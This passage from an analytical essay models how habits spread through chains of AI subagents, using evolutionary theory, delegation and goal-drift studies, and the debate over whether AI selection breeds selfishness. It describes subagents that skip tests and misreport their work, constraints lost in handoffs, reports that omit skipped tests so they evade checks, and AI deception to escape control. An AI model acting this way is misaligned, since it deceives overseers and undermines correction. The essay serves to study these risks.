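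### What each channel copies

The weights are the most exact channel of inheritance but the least useful for selection, because every subagent on one model gets the same weights. They make a subagent resemble the whole population rather than its parent in particular. The choice of model, however, can pass from a particular parent to its offspring. According to Anthropic, a subagent created by another subagent in Claude Code runs by default on its creator's model. If an orchestrator on Opus starts a reviewer on Haiku, a smaller model, the reviewer's own subagents also run on Haiku. The choice passes down that branch without error because it is a setting, which no model has to put into words.

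Templates and project instruction files also reach the subagent word for word. The template's text becomes part of the subagent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any task. But Claude Code reads both from disk, so a subagent gets the same text whether or not its creator has drifted. The creator's experience reaches the subagent through these files only if an agent edits them. Claude Code detects an edited template within a few seconds and uses the new version for the next subagent of that type, whichever agent creates it.

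A fork gets far more than an ordinary subagent does, because it starts with its creator's system prompt, tools, model and message history, including every false start and any work the creator did without running tests. If the harness has already replaced the older messages with a summary, the fork gets the summary. Claude Code doesn't let a fork create further forks, so copying this extensive lasts for one generation. If a fork creates ordinary subagents, it has to brief them as any other agent would.

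Anthropic tells developers who use its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude Code's harness, that the prompt string, or brief, is the only content they pass from the parent to an ordinary subagent, meaning one that isn't a fork. The files the parent has read, the errors it has met and the decisions it has made don't reach the subagent unless the parent includes them in the brief. Even the notes it includes may be reworded, because a model writes each brief afresh.

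Claude Code can give all subagents of one type a shared directory of notes that outlasts the conversation. When a new subagent starts, the harness copies the first 200 lines of the main notes file into its system prompt, or the first 25 kilobytes if that comes sooner. Every later subagent of that type therefore receives an exact copy of the lines near the top, but has to open the file to see the rest. Subagents can also edit the file, and are instructed to trim it when it outgrows the limit, so a line that has been copied exactly many times can still be changed or deleted.

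Reports pass text the other way, from subagent to orchestrator. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates the harness's messages or mentions permission settings, and may add a backslash or a warning line, but it removes nothing. It also adds a header to tell the orchestrator that instructions in the report don't carry the user's authority. A sentence such as "full tests time out, so I checked types only" triggers neither the backslash nor the warning and arrives unchanged. Most of the loss happens when the subagent decides what to report and when the orchestrator decides what to repeat.

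### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity, Q, is the probability that a given trait of a parent agent is still present in an agent made from it. Q can differ between traits in the same system. It may be close to 1 for the choice of model passed down a nested branch and close to 0 for an incidental remark in a long report.

An engineer could estimate Q by taking a trait such as an explicit instruction to run the tests, finding n parents that have it, and counting the x offspring that have it too. The estimate is x/n. Some offspring would have the instruction anyway because the orchestrator's model tends to write it, so she also needs b, the rate at which it appears in the offspring of parents that lack it. Q − b is the slope of a line fitted to offspring against parents, and biologists estimate heritability from slopes of this kind. In the earlier example, the orchestrator's model dropped the instruction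 30% of the time and restored it 10% of the time, so Q is 0.7, b is 0.1 and the slope is 0.6.

If a trait survives one brief with probability Q, and surviving the first brief makes it neither easier nor harder to survive the second, it survives both with probability Q × Q. After k briefs, the probability is

Q^k

| Fidelity per brief | After 3 briefs | After 5 briefs | After 10 briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
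| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.97 | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.70 | 34% | 17% | 3% |

At a fidelity of 0.97, half the lineages lose the trait after about 23 briefs, compared with two briefs at 0.7. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use the same formula for losses from delegation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, where a 3% loss at each step compounds to 26.3% over ten agents. The 3% is an illustration, not a measurement. The fidelity that selection requires depends on how many extra descendants a variant leaves.

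Claude Code's default limit of three layers of subagents keeps k, the number of briefs a trait must pass through, small within a nested branch, but successive waves have no such limit. A rough estimate of Q, the chance that a trait survives one brief, is nearly useless for forecasting over many waves. If 14 of 20 offspring keep the trait, the 95% confidence interval for Q runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, so the predicted chance that the trait survives five briefs runs from about 3% to 46%.

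### When the formula fails

The formula q^k assumes that every brief carries the same risk of loss, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that half the lines in a set of notes are so prominent that no orchestrator ever drops them, while each of the others has a 0.4 probability of surviving each brief. The average survival rate for the first brief is still 0.7. After five briefs, though, 51% of the lines survive, rather than the 17% given by q^k, because the fragile lines are lost early and the prominent ones remain. Differences between models have the same effect, so an average over several models could badly mislead anyone forecasting a run in which every agent uses the same one.

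The formula also counts only unbroken descent. With Q at 0.7 and b at 0.1, the instruction to run the tests is present in 31% of lineages after five briefs, but only 17% have passed it on every time. In the other 14%, an orchestrator dropped the instruction and a later one wrote it again. An observer who saw only the last generation would overestimate how often the instruction was inherited.

Perez and colleagues, in their 2024 experiments with chains of models retelling a text, derived a formula that allows for this. If s is the slope over one block of 50 retellings and l is the attractor, then after k blocks

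value = l + s^k × (initial value − l)

The starting text's influence shrinks by the factor s with each block, much as a trait does with Q, but the value settles at the attractor instead of at zero. Of the four traits measured in the same texts (toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length), toxicity had the strongest attractors. Traits in the same text can therefore have quite different fidelities. A text's difficulty could also persist through a single pass and then change greatly over a long chain, so a value of Q measured over one brief may not hold for the tenth.

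Later work tested practical editing instead of retelling. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) put documents of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens through relays of 20 interactions, using only reversible edits so that damage would show up without a reference answer. Longer documents and longer relays made the damage worse. These results are a better guide to current practice than the 2024 chains, though editing a document differs from briefing a subagent about it.

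### What briefs lose and what they add

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested what happens to a simple question when an agent delegates it once. They asked for the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, national growth rates and the launch years of products. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator had to send each item to an executor, a fresh copy of the same model that could search but saw only the orchestrator's brief. In a third, the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate. They tested four models from 2025 on facts from before and after the models' training cutoffs.

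On older facts, average accuracy was 77% with or without forced delegation. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating system 66%. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates fell much further, from 89% to 35%.

Much of the trouble came from details that the orchestrators added. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its executor to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The executor answered 2015, which was correct for the song. When GPT-5 specified in a brief what kind of work a recent book's title referred to, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. Briefs can therefore mutate by addition as well as by loss, and the executors often followed the added text. One executor, sent to look for a film called *The Calamity Club*, came across evidence of the 2026 novel three times and still answered 1913.

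Information was also lost when executors reported back to the orchestrator. When a web page refused access, the single agent answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. The single agent could detect the failure and try another source, but an orchestrator received no sign of it unless the executor reported it. Telling executors to report such failures raised GPT-5's accuracy on growth rates from 35% to 44% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 73% to 64%. These figures measure accuracy, not Q, and cover only one generation, but they show that a model can misinform a copy of itself about a task that fits in one sentence.

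A brief can also keep the words of an instruction but lose its binding force. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave a reviewing agent a request with a missing approval, such as sending a document outside the company before the security team had cleared it. The reviewer identified the problem in all 1,296 episodes. A model then wrote a handoff, and a third agent acted on it. When the handoff stated directly that the action was blocked, the third agent never took it. When the handoff deferred responsibility for the approval, the block lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the third agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Compression over several steps weakened 97.2% of the blocks but led to the forbidden action in only 31.9% of cases.

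Fidelity therefore depends on what counts as the trait. After a light summary, 25% of the handoffs had lost the block but no agent took the forbidden action, so Q was 0.75 for the text and 1 for the behaviour. For the migration, the behaviour matters more, because a brief that says "the tests are slow, run them where practical" still mentions the tests, but the agent that reads it may never run them. Sun and colleagues designed their handoffs to put constraints under strain, and the steps in the longest chains were simulated within a single response, so 97.2% isn't the rate to expect in an ordinary run. But *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) lists several other studies from the same year in which constraints were lost when a task was divided among agents, even without an adversary.

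The wording mattered a great deal. Sun and colleagues restored the stop label, the missing condition, the person responsible and the safe alternative in 64 damaged handoffs. The share of agents that recognized the block rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to none. When everything except the stop label was restored, only 40.6% of agents recognized the block. A short, blunt line may thus have a much higher Q than a careful explanation, whether the line is "skip the tests" or "run the tests".

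### What a full record passes on

A fork avoids the losses of a brief because nobody rewrites the parent's context, but it also inherits what a brief would have left out. The closest evidence comes from experiments on agents that drift from the goal in their system prompt. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages pressed them to care about the environment, or the reverse. Every agent drifted to some extent.

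Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which kept to their goal almost perfectly over 30 steps. They then took the record of one run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had drifted, and had each newer model continue from it for ten more steps, with a system prompt that still asked for profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason first, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

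So an agent can pick up a habit from a record that never recommends it, even when the contrary instruction is still intact at the top. Menon and colleagues note that the earlier study pointed to pattern-matching as the main cause of drift. A fork of a migration agent that skipped tests would be in a similar position. Its system prompt might still say to run the tests, while the history below it showed file after file converted without them.

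The experiment differs importantly from a fork because the newer models were continuing another model's record. In a further test, each model continued its own record. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and the experimenters then rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch goals. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning generally did too.

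The experiments show that inheritance through a full record is possible and varies sharply between models, but they don't establish a general value of Q for forks. They used models that have since been superseded, and the main test relied on a single drifted record. The effect was also much weaker in a second setting, where agents put emergency room patients in order. There, only Qwen3-235B remained noticeably off course after continuing a record of drift under pressure.

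### Passing on what an agent has learned

A blacksmith's children don't inherit his muscles, because in animals the cells that become eggs and sperm are largely sealed off from what happens to the rest of the body. Offspring therefore inherit their parents' genes but not their experience. Some bacteria, however, store fragments of an attacking virus's DNA in their own and pass this record on when they divide. Subagents normally inherit their parent's experience, as the notes about slow tests showed.

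This makes change faster than in most organisms. If one of the ten subagents finds that a test suite needs a particular setting to finish in reasonable time, its notes can pass that setting to every agent in the next wave, so none of them has to discover it by chance. Mistaken lessons can spread through the notes just as quickly.

An orchestrator can also warn a new subagent about its predecessor's mistake without passing on the mistake itself. Ruan and colleagues prompted their orchestrator for software installation tasks to check a finished subagent's work against the original task. If it finds a gap, it writes in the next brief that the previous subagent claimed to be done but missed a specific requirement. Each new subagent starts in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the working environment), so the earlier one's files are gone and the new subagent may inherit only this text from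 it.

The parent–offspring slope can be negative if the orchestrator notices a fault in a subagent and corrects it in the successors. Suppose the successors of careful subagents skip the tests 20% of the time, while the successors of skippers skip them only 5% of the time because the orchestrator flagged the problem. The slope is then −0.15, and giving the skippers more successors would make skipping rarer. This reversal has no counterpart in ordinary genetic inheritance, and it depends entirely on the orchestrator noticing the fault.

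### Why the note has the lineage

Genes in animals pass almost entirely from parent to offspring, but text in a multi-agent system can also move sideways between agents and up from a subagent to its parent. A subagent can read notes written by a sibling. In Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool starts with a list of the other named agents in the session and can write to them directly. Every report also carries text from a subagent to the agent that created it. Bacteria do something similar to the sideways transfer when they pass small rings of DNA to unrelated neighbours, but they don't change their parents as a subagent's report can.

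A single subagent can influence an unusually large number of later subagents when the orchestrator adopts something from its notes. Suppose the line "full tests time out, check types only" has a 70% chance of getting from one subagent's notes into the orchestrator's plans, and from there a 70% chance of getting into each of ten new briefs. On average, 4.9 of the ten new subagents receive it. Because all ten depend on the same first step, a habit in a run of this kind tends to spread widely or not at all. There is a 30% chance that none of the ten receives the line, compared with about 0.1% if each had its own separate route with the same overall chance of success.

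Because of these routes, an agent's ancestry can differ from the ancestry of what it carries. Suppose an orchestrator creates subagents A, B, C and D, so none of them is another's parent. A writes the line about checking types in its notes, and B and C, which are already running, copy it into theirs. A's report also mentions the line, and the orchestrator adds it to the briefs for two new subagents. It bases the rest of those briefs on the notes of D, a careful subagent. By the broad measure of which notes the briefs drew on most, the new subagents descend from D, but they skip the tests because of the line A wrote.

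Counting copies of the line gives the right answer here, with one parent, four offspring and a traceable path to each. If we count agents instead, D appears to have two offspring that lost its careful habit, and A appears to have almost none, although its line now exists in four new places. Fitness, w, then has to mean the number of new copies of a note that agents can copy in turn. An agent that reads the line in a shared file adds to this number only if it writes the line into a note, a report or a brief.

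Tracing the text's ancestry sentence by sentence is a precaution when a brief draws on several earlier agents, but it becomes necessary once notes also pass between agents that are not parent and child. The text still needs agents to copy it, much as a virus needs the cells it infects. The family tree of the agents matches that of the text only when each agent gets its text from a single source, as when a fork inherits one conversation and then reads nothing from its siblings.

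## Which subagents leave more descendants, and is it because of their traits?

Even a habit that passes perfectly from agent to agent spreads by selection only if the agents that have it leave more successors than the rest. Copies of one model have no built-in differences in fertility. Differences arise during a run, at points where the harness or the orchestrator carries some agents' text further than others'. At each of these points, both an agent's traits and the job it happened to get can raise its number of successors.

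### Where the counts diverge

The most direct reason some agents leave more descendants than others is that only some have permission to create agents. In the system that Ruan and colleagues built, the orchestrator can only delegate or finish, and the agents it creates can't delegate. In OpenClaw, another agent system, subagents can by default create others down to a depth of five, and each can have up to five active children, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Where many agents have permission, those that delegate more readily leave more descendants.

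How early an agent delegates can also affect how many descendants it leaves. Claude Code sets no limit on the total number of subagents in a session, but by default only 20 can run at once. Further requests fail until a slot is free, so an agent that delegates early can take slots that a slower sibling would have used. A branch can outgrow its neighbours in OpenClaw too, but there each agent that creates others has its own limit on running children, so one branch's early start doesn't take slots from the others.

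An agent that is terminated early can't create the successors it otherwise would have. In OpenClaw, cancelling an agent also cancels all the subagents below it. A Claude Code template can cap a subagent's turns, and a subagent that reaches the cap stops and returns partial output. An agent that spends a dozen turns on slow tests is more likely to reach the cap than one that skips them.

Retries can instead favor subagents that fail. If an orchestrator hands a failed job to a new subagent and includes the failed agent's notes in the brief, the failed agent gains a successor it would not have had if it had succeeded. If the orchestrator does this routinely, agents that give up early and write long notes about why could leave more copies of their text than agents that finish.

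Orchestrators can also run several attempts at one job and keep the best. Anthropic recommends forks for trying several approaches from the same starting point. If the orchestrator continues from only one of five attempts, that attempt has all the successors and the other four have none. Which traits help an attempt get chosen depends on how the orchestrator compares the attempts. Working code helps when it compares test results, but when it compares the subagents' own reports, confident wording helps too.

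Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, gives a rough idea of how steep this kind of preference can be. He models a search for a better way to train an AI model as a growing graph of steps, in which each new step is a variant of an earlier one. The chance that a step becomes the parent of the next variant is proportional to

e^(1.4 × δ)

where δ is the step's improvement over what it was built on. One extra unit of improvement brings about four times as many variants. Chai fitted the 1.4 to two real searches, one for a language model and one for an image generator. The steps are recipes, though, not agents. The fit also reproduces how unevenly variants were spread across parents, which doesn't establish that improvement was the cause, because the model assumes that.

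When an orchestrator reuses notes, agents whose notes are clear and ready in time have an advantage. A template can gain an advantage from its description. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests saving a template when the same kind of subagent keeps coming up. Claude then uses it whenever a task matches the template's description. A template described as suitable for any code change will match more tasks than one described as suitable for database changes, even if its instructions are worse. Anthropic also suggests adding "use proactively" to a description to encourage delegation. If agents wrote new templates by copying much-used old ones, such phrases could spread regardless of how good the instructions were.

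A limited token budget favours cheap agents even if nobody compares their work. A branch with 1.2 million tokens can pay for 12 agents that use 100,000 each, or 20 that use 60,000 each. Cost can also enter the orchestrator's choices. Ruan and colleagues define their orchestrator's objective as the average value of

success − λ × cost

where success is 1 or 0 and λ sets the price of each unit of cost. If running the tests costs c and raises the probability of success by d, skipping them scores higher whenever λc is greater than d. With a reliable final check, d may be large. If the orchestrator counts a job as successful because the subagent's report calls it finished, d is close to zero, and almost any price on cost favours skipping.

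### Trait or assignment

A subagent that converts 3,000 files will probably create more helpers than one that converts 30, regardless of their traits. Anthropic's documentation mentions a reviewer that creates one verifier for each problem it finds. If such a reviewer creates twelve verifiers, it may have a tendency to report trivial problems, or the code may contain twelve problems. Only the tendency could lead the reviewer's successors to create many verifiers when they review different code.

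The assignment of directories can make a useless habit look advantageous. Suppose five of the migration's ten subagents get large directories, and each supplies notes for three second-wave agents because much work remains there. The other five get small directories and supply notes for one agent each. Large directories also have slower tests, so three of the five agents on them skip the tests, while only one of the five on small directories does. These four skippers supply notes for ten of the twenty second-wave agents. If each second-wave agent copies the testing habit of the agent whose notes it receives, the share of skippers rises from 40% to 50%.

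The size of an agent's directory caused both the test-skipping and the extra successors. Among agents with directories of the same size, skippers and careful agents had exactly the same number of successors, so skipping the tests did not cause the difference. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, warn that a common cause of this kind can make a trait covary with fitness. They use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a trait, where the trait causes the difference in fitness, and selection *of* a trait, where the two merely go together. The migration in this example has selection of test-skipping but not selection for it, so it fails Godfrey-Smith's causal test.

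The increase is still real, and it can continue. If second-wave agents inherit the size of the directory along with the notes, and the counts stay at three and one, the share of skippers rises again to 56%. Shuffling the directories between waves would stop the increase, but making the tests faster for agents that already have the habit wouldn't, because speed didn't cause it.

Comparing agents with similar directories removes the influence of size, but other common causes may remain. In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) criticizes Okasha and Otsuka for setting aside hidden common causes, because such causes can make the effects impossible to estimate. An engineer can avoid this problem by inserting the line about skipping the tests into the notes of randomly chosen agents and counting their successors. Random choice breaks the link between the line and any common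 causes, whether hidden or known.

### The Price equation, term by term

Suppose she does this and finds that skipping the tests does raise an agent's count of successors. Two of the ten agents skip the tests and leave three successors each. Of the other eight, four leave one successor each and four leave none, an average of 0.5. The second wave therefore has ten agents, and average fitness is 1. Among the successors of the agents that run the tests, 2% start skipping them.

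As before, the Price equation splits the change in the share of skippers into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄) · Δz]

The first term is the part due to selection. The skippers are 20% of the first wave but the parents of 60% of the second, so the first term is 40 percentage points, or 0.40. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that this term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of relative fitness against the trait. Here the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the slope is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which again gives 0.40.

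The second term covers changes between parent and offspring. With a fidelity of 0.9, the skippers' successors are 10 points less likely to skip than their parents, and they make up 60% of the new wave. The careful agents' successors are 2 points more likely to skip, and they make up 40%. The term is therefore

0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.02 = −0.052

The share of skippers rises by 40 − 5.2 = 34.8 percentage points, from 20% to 54.8%. With a fidelity of 0.1, the second term is −53.2 points, and the share falls to 6.8% even though each skipper leaves six times as many successors as a careful agent.

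| Fidelity | First term | Second term | Skippers in the next wave | Skippers if all agents had equal fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +40.0 points | −5.2 points | 54.8% | 19.6% |
| 0.32 | +40.0 points | −40.0 points | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.1 | +40.0 points | −53.2 points | 6.8% | 3.6% |

The first term is the same in every row, which makes it a poor guide to how much difference selection made. Okasha and Otsuka point out that fitness appears in both terms, because a parent with many offspring also contributes more copying errors. They propose asking what would have happened if every individual had had the same fitness and nothing else had changed. With a fidelity of 0.9, the share would have been 19.6%, so selection added about 35 points. With a fidelity of 0.1, it added only about 3. (The four careful agents without successors have no observed copying rate. The calculation gives them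 the 2% they would presumably have had, which is the convention Okasha and Otsuka prefer.)

Glymour rejects this counterfactual method and prefers partial derivatives, which measure how the result responds to a small change in one quantity. In the example, each extra percentage point of fidelity adds 0.6 points to the share of skippers, because skippers are the parents of 60% of the new wave.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true by definition for any two populations linked by descent, and not a prediction. An engineer can't use it to predict that skippers will leave three successors or that the notes will keep the habit 90% of the time. She has to measure those numbers, and they may change from one wave to the next.

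### How faithful does copying have to be?

A new habit usually starts in one or two agents, so the most important question is whether it can grow while it is rare. Let w_v be the fitness of agents with the variant and w_o the fitness of the others. If the variant's share p is very small, nearly everyone is an ordinary agent and average fitness is close to w_o. Leaving aside agents that pick up the habit anew, the variant's share in the next wave is about

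p × Q × w_v / w_o

This is larger than p only if

Q > w_o / w_v

In the example, the threshold is 0.5 / 3, or 1/6. A habit that gives its carriers six times as many successors can spread when it is rare, even if nearly five out of six copies lose it.

In the table, however, the share of skippers only held steady at a fidelity of 0.32. At a share of 20%, the skippers already supply more than half of the next wave, so they compete largely with one another. Average fitness is then 1, not 0.5, which makes it harder to gain share. If Q is between 1/6 and 0.32, the share falls from 20% but levels off above zero. As long as the two fitnesses keep the same ratio, the level it approaches is

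(Q × w_v − w_o) / (w_v − w_o)

This is 88% at a fidelity of 0.9, 10% at 0.25, and zero at 1/6.

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, use nearly the same model for viruses. They multiply each type's fitness by the fraction of its offspring that carry no mutation, and call the product its replacement rate. As mutation increases, the fitter type's replacement rate can fall below that of a less fit type that copies more reliably. The fitter type then disappears, despite having more offspring. The two rates are equal at the error threshold, which Manfred Eigen discovered in 1971.

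Eigen's version limits how much information a lineage can keep. If a genome has L letters and each survives copying with probability q, the whole sequence survives with probability q^L, which shrinks quickly as L grows. The same applies to a habit that works only if several lines of notes all reach the next brief. Suppose each line has an independent 70% chance of getting there. With a sixfold advantage, the habit can have at most five lines, since 0.7^5 is just above 1/6. At 90% per line, it can have 17. If the advantage is only 20%, the habit can have only one line, even at 90%. A short instruction such as "check types only" can therefore spread at error rates that would eliminate a longer procedure with the same benefits.

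Bull and colleagues show that no exact threshold exists if the less fit type can mutate back into the fitter one, although a low rate of back mutation makes little practical difference. Something similar happens in the migration, where 2% of careful agents' successors begin skipping the tests on their own. At a fidelity of 0.1, this keeps the share of skippers at about 3% instead of zero, so a small, steady share of skippers is not in itself evidence of a lineage.

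The threshold also concerns a type's share of the population, not its numbers. Bull and colleagues distinguish it from extinction, which happens when even the best type can't replace itself. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 agents skip the tests in a run that is winding down, and skippers really do leave 3 successors each while careful agents leave 0.5. At a fidelity of 0.25, about 15 of the skippers' 60 successors also skip the tests. The second wave has 550 agents in total, so even without counting careful agents' successors that start skipping, the skippers' share rises from 2% to 2.7% as their number falls from 20 to 15.

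The figure of 1/6 depends on there being only two kinds of agent. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* argues that whether an error threshold exists, and where, depends on how fitness varies across all possible types. Notes can change gradually. If "skip the tests" becomes "run the tests where practical", the original wording is lost, but the new agent may still finish early and leave extra successors. The habit could then persist with less accurate copying than the two-type model requires.

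### Why chance can swamp a small advantage

The calculations so far give averages. Gardner notes that biologists often define fitness as an expected number of offspring, to separate selection from luck. With ten agents, luck usually has a larger effect than selection. Suppose two of the ten skip the tests, skipping raises an agent's expected number of successors by 10%, and copying is perfect. The orchestrator creates ten new agents and picks each one's parent independently, with probability proportional to fitness. The expected share of agents that skip the tests rises from 20% to 21.6%, but the standard deviation is 13 percentage points.

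The table gives the effect of different advantages in the same setting. The number of waves needed is for a population large enough for luck to average out.

| Fitness relative to the others | Fidelity needed when rare | Waves to go from 20% to 50% with perfect copying | Chance that the share falls in the next wave of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 140 | 37% |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 15 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 10% |
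| 6 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.2% |

With no advantage, the share would fall 38% of the time, so an advantage of 1% or 10% makes little difference in any one wave. Through luck, a habit that reduces an agent's expected successors by 10% still becomes more common in the next wave 27% of the time.

A common rule of thumb in population genetics is that selection reliably overcomes chance only when a trait's advantage is well above 1/N, where N is the population size. The advantage must therefore be well above 10% among ten agents, or 1% among a hundred. Willison quotes a description of the model Kimi K2.5 as able to direct up to 100 subagents.

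The agents that influence the next briefs are often far fewer than the agents that ran. If an orchestrator reads 300 reports but bases the next briefs on three sets of notes picked at random, only three agents can pass on their habits. When one agent in five skips the tests, there is a 51% chance that all three sets come from agents that ran them, and skipping then disappears from the briefs. Making skippers' notes 10% more likely to be picked lowers that chance only to 48%.

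Small advantages also take time to spread. Even without chance or copying errors, the skippers would need 15 waves to grow from 20% to 50% of the population with a 10% advantage, and many runs finish long before that.

Copying errors impose a separate limit that a larger population doesn't remove. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains that the error threshold depends only weakly on population size and exists even in an infinite population. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, a light summary kept the wording of a safety block in 75% of handoffs. If notes about testing survived at the same rate, a rare habit would need to give its carriers at least a third more successors than other agents to avoid becoming rarer.

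Large advantages can overcome both limits. A sixfold advantage needs only one wave and works even when copying is very poor, and an orchestrator that bases every new brief on its preferred agent's notes can create an even larger one. But the cause is hard to identify afterwards. If two skippers supply six of the ten successors in a single run, the trait, the directories or luck could explain it. Repeating the run with the trait assigned at random would quickly reveal a sixfold effect, but a 10% effect would need about 275 repetitions for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

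## Does it count as natural selection if the orchestrator does the choosing?

An orchestrator that bases every new brief on its preferred subagent's notes does roughly what a farmer does when choosing which bull will sire next year's calves. This is selective breeding, in which a chooser decides which variants reproduce. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders before turning to nature, where no one chooses. Researchers who ask whether AI systems evolve disagree about how much it matters whether someone does the choosing. They mostly have whole AI products in mind rather than the subagents of a single run, but much of their argument applies to subagents too.

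### Selfish machines or obedient dogs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI populations will easily meet Lewontin's three conditions. It predicts that there will be many agents with different goals and abilities, that developers will base new agents on old ones, and that some designs will spread further than others. Hendrycks doesn't require agents to reproduce, only that there be some resemblance between one version and the next.

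He also argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better and companies will copy it. An agent can also spread if it only appears useful.

For now, people choose which AI systems to copy. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that companies choose what keeps them competitive, not what they would ideally want, so he sees little point in separating their choices from natural selection. He also cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, likewise treats artificial selection as a type of natural selection.

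In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept most of this but reject the conclusion. Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from or why some variants reproduce more, so breeding satisfies them. Boudry and Friederich consider whether to call it natural selection a merely verbal question. They object that Hendrycks establishes selection in this broad sense and then predicts selfishness, which follows only from blind selection. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and differ in how many puppies they have, yet many breeds are meek because people kill or decline to breed dogs that attack humans.

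Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems count as domesticated by this test. They add that this doesn't make the systems safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

Their main point seems right. The three conditions imply that some heritable trait will spread, but not which one, and if an orchestrator reliably preferred careful subagents, carefulness would spread. But Hendrycks is also right that a chooser may have little choice. An orchestrator with a small token budget will favour subagents that use few tokens, even if it would otherwise prefer thorough ones.

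### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a second distinction in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They report that even very simple digital ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception. They fear that AI development could slide from the breeder scenario into the ecosystem one.

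According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, animal and plant breeders have selected traits that don't affect human control of reproduction, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken that control. The release also warns that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

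The same thing could happen in the migration without any agent intending it. Suppose the notes of 100 subagents all contain a line about skipping the tests. In their reports, 80 admit to skipping them and 20 don't mention the tests. If the orchestrator rejects the notes of all 80, it removes most of the skippers, but the 20 that remain are the ones whose reports don't mention it. If later subagents also inherit this style of reporting, the orchestrator's usual check will catch far fewer of them.

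If human control ends, a decline in behaviour could be hard to see at first. In a mathematical model, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that a population's makeup doesn't change immediately when control ends. Behaviour soon afterwards may therefore look much better than what selection eventually sustains.

### The exchange with Boudry

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argued that today's AI is much further from an ecosystem than Müller and colleagues suggest. Quillette ran a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS published a condensed version as a commentary in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry answered them in *What Does AI Want?*

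Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, many users, hobbyists and competitors influence its spread, so the process looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan. Different breeders wanted different things, which made it less likely that one type would win everywhere. An orchestrated run lacks this diversity, since one orchestrator, or several copies of the same model, may make every choice.

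As an example of selection for cognitive ability, Boudry points to chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far outplay the best humans and are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation arises only through deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess comparison is weaker for agents that can run commands and create other agents, since a chess program can only choose moves.

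In their reply, Müller and colleagues stress that even controlled breeding can go wrong because the evaluation of complex AI will be "phenotypic", meaning that breeders will judge a system by what it visibly does and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Rare failures are indeed easy to miss, since a tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Boudry accepts that selecting this way carries some risk but calls it normal, because dog breeders selected visible traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. His earlier paper with Friederich also mentions potato breeders whose plants sometimes turned poisonous.

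The disagreement over deception is the most relevant to subagents. Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, then use that leverage to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry objects that deception in biology requires something with a stake in the outcome, such as a moth's genes, which leave more copies when the moth's pattern fools birds. A deployed language model has no such stake, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

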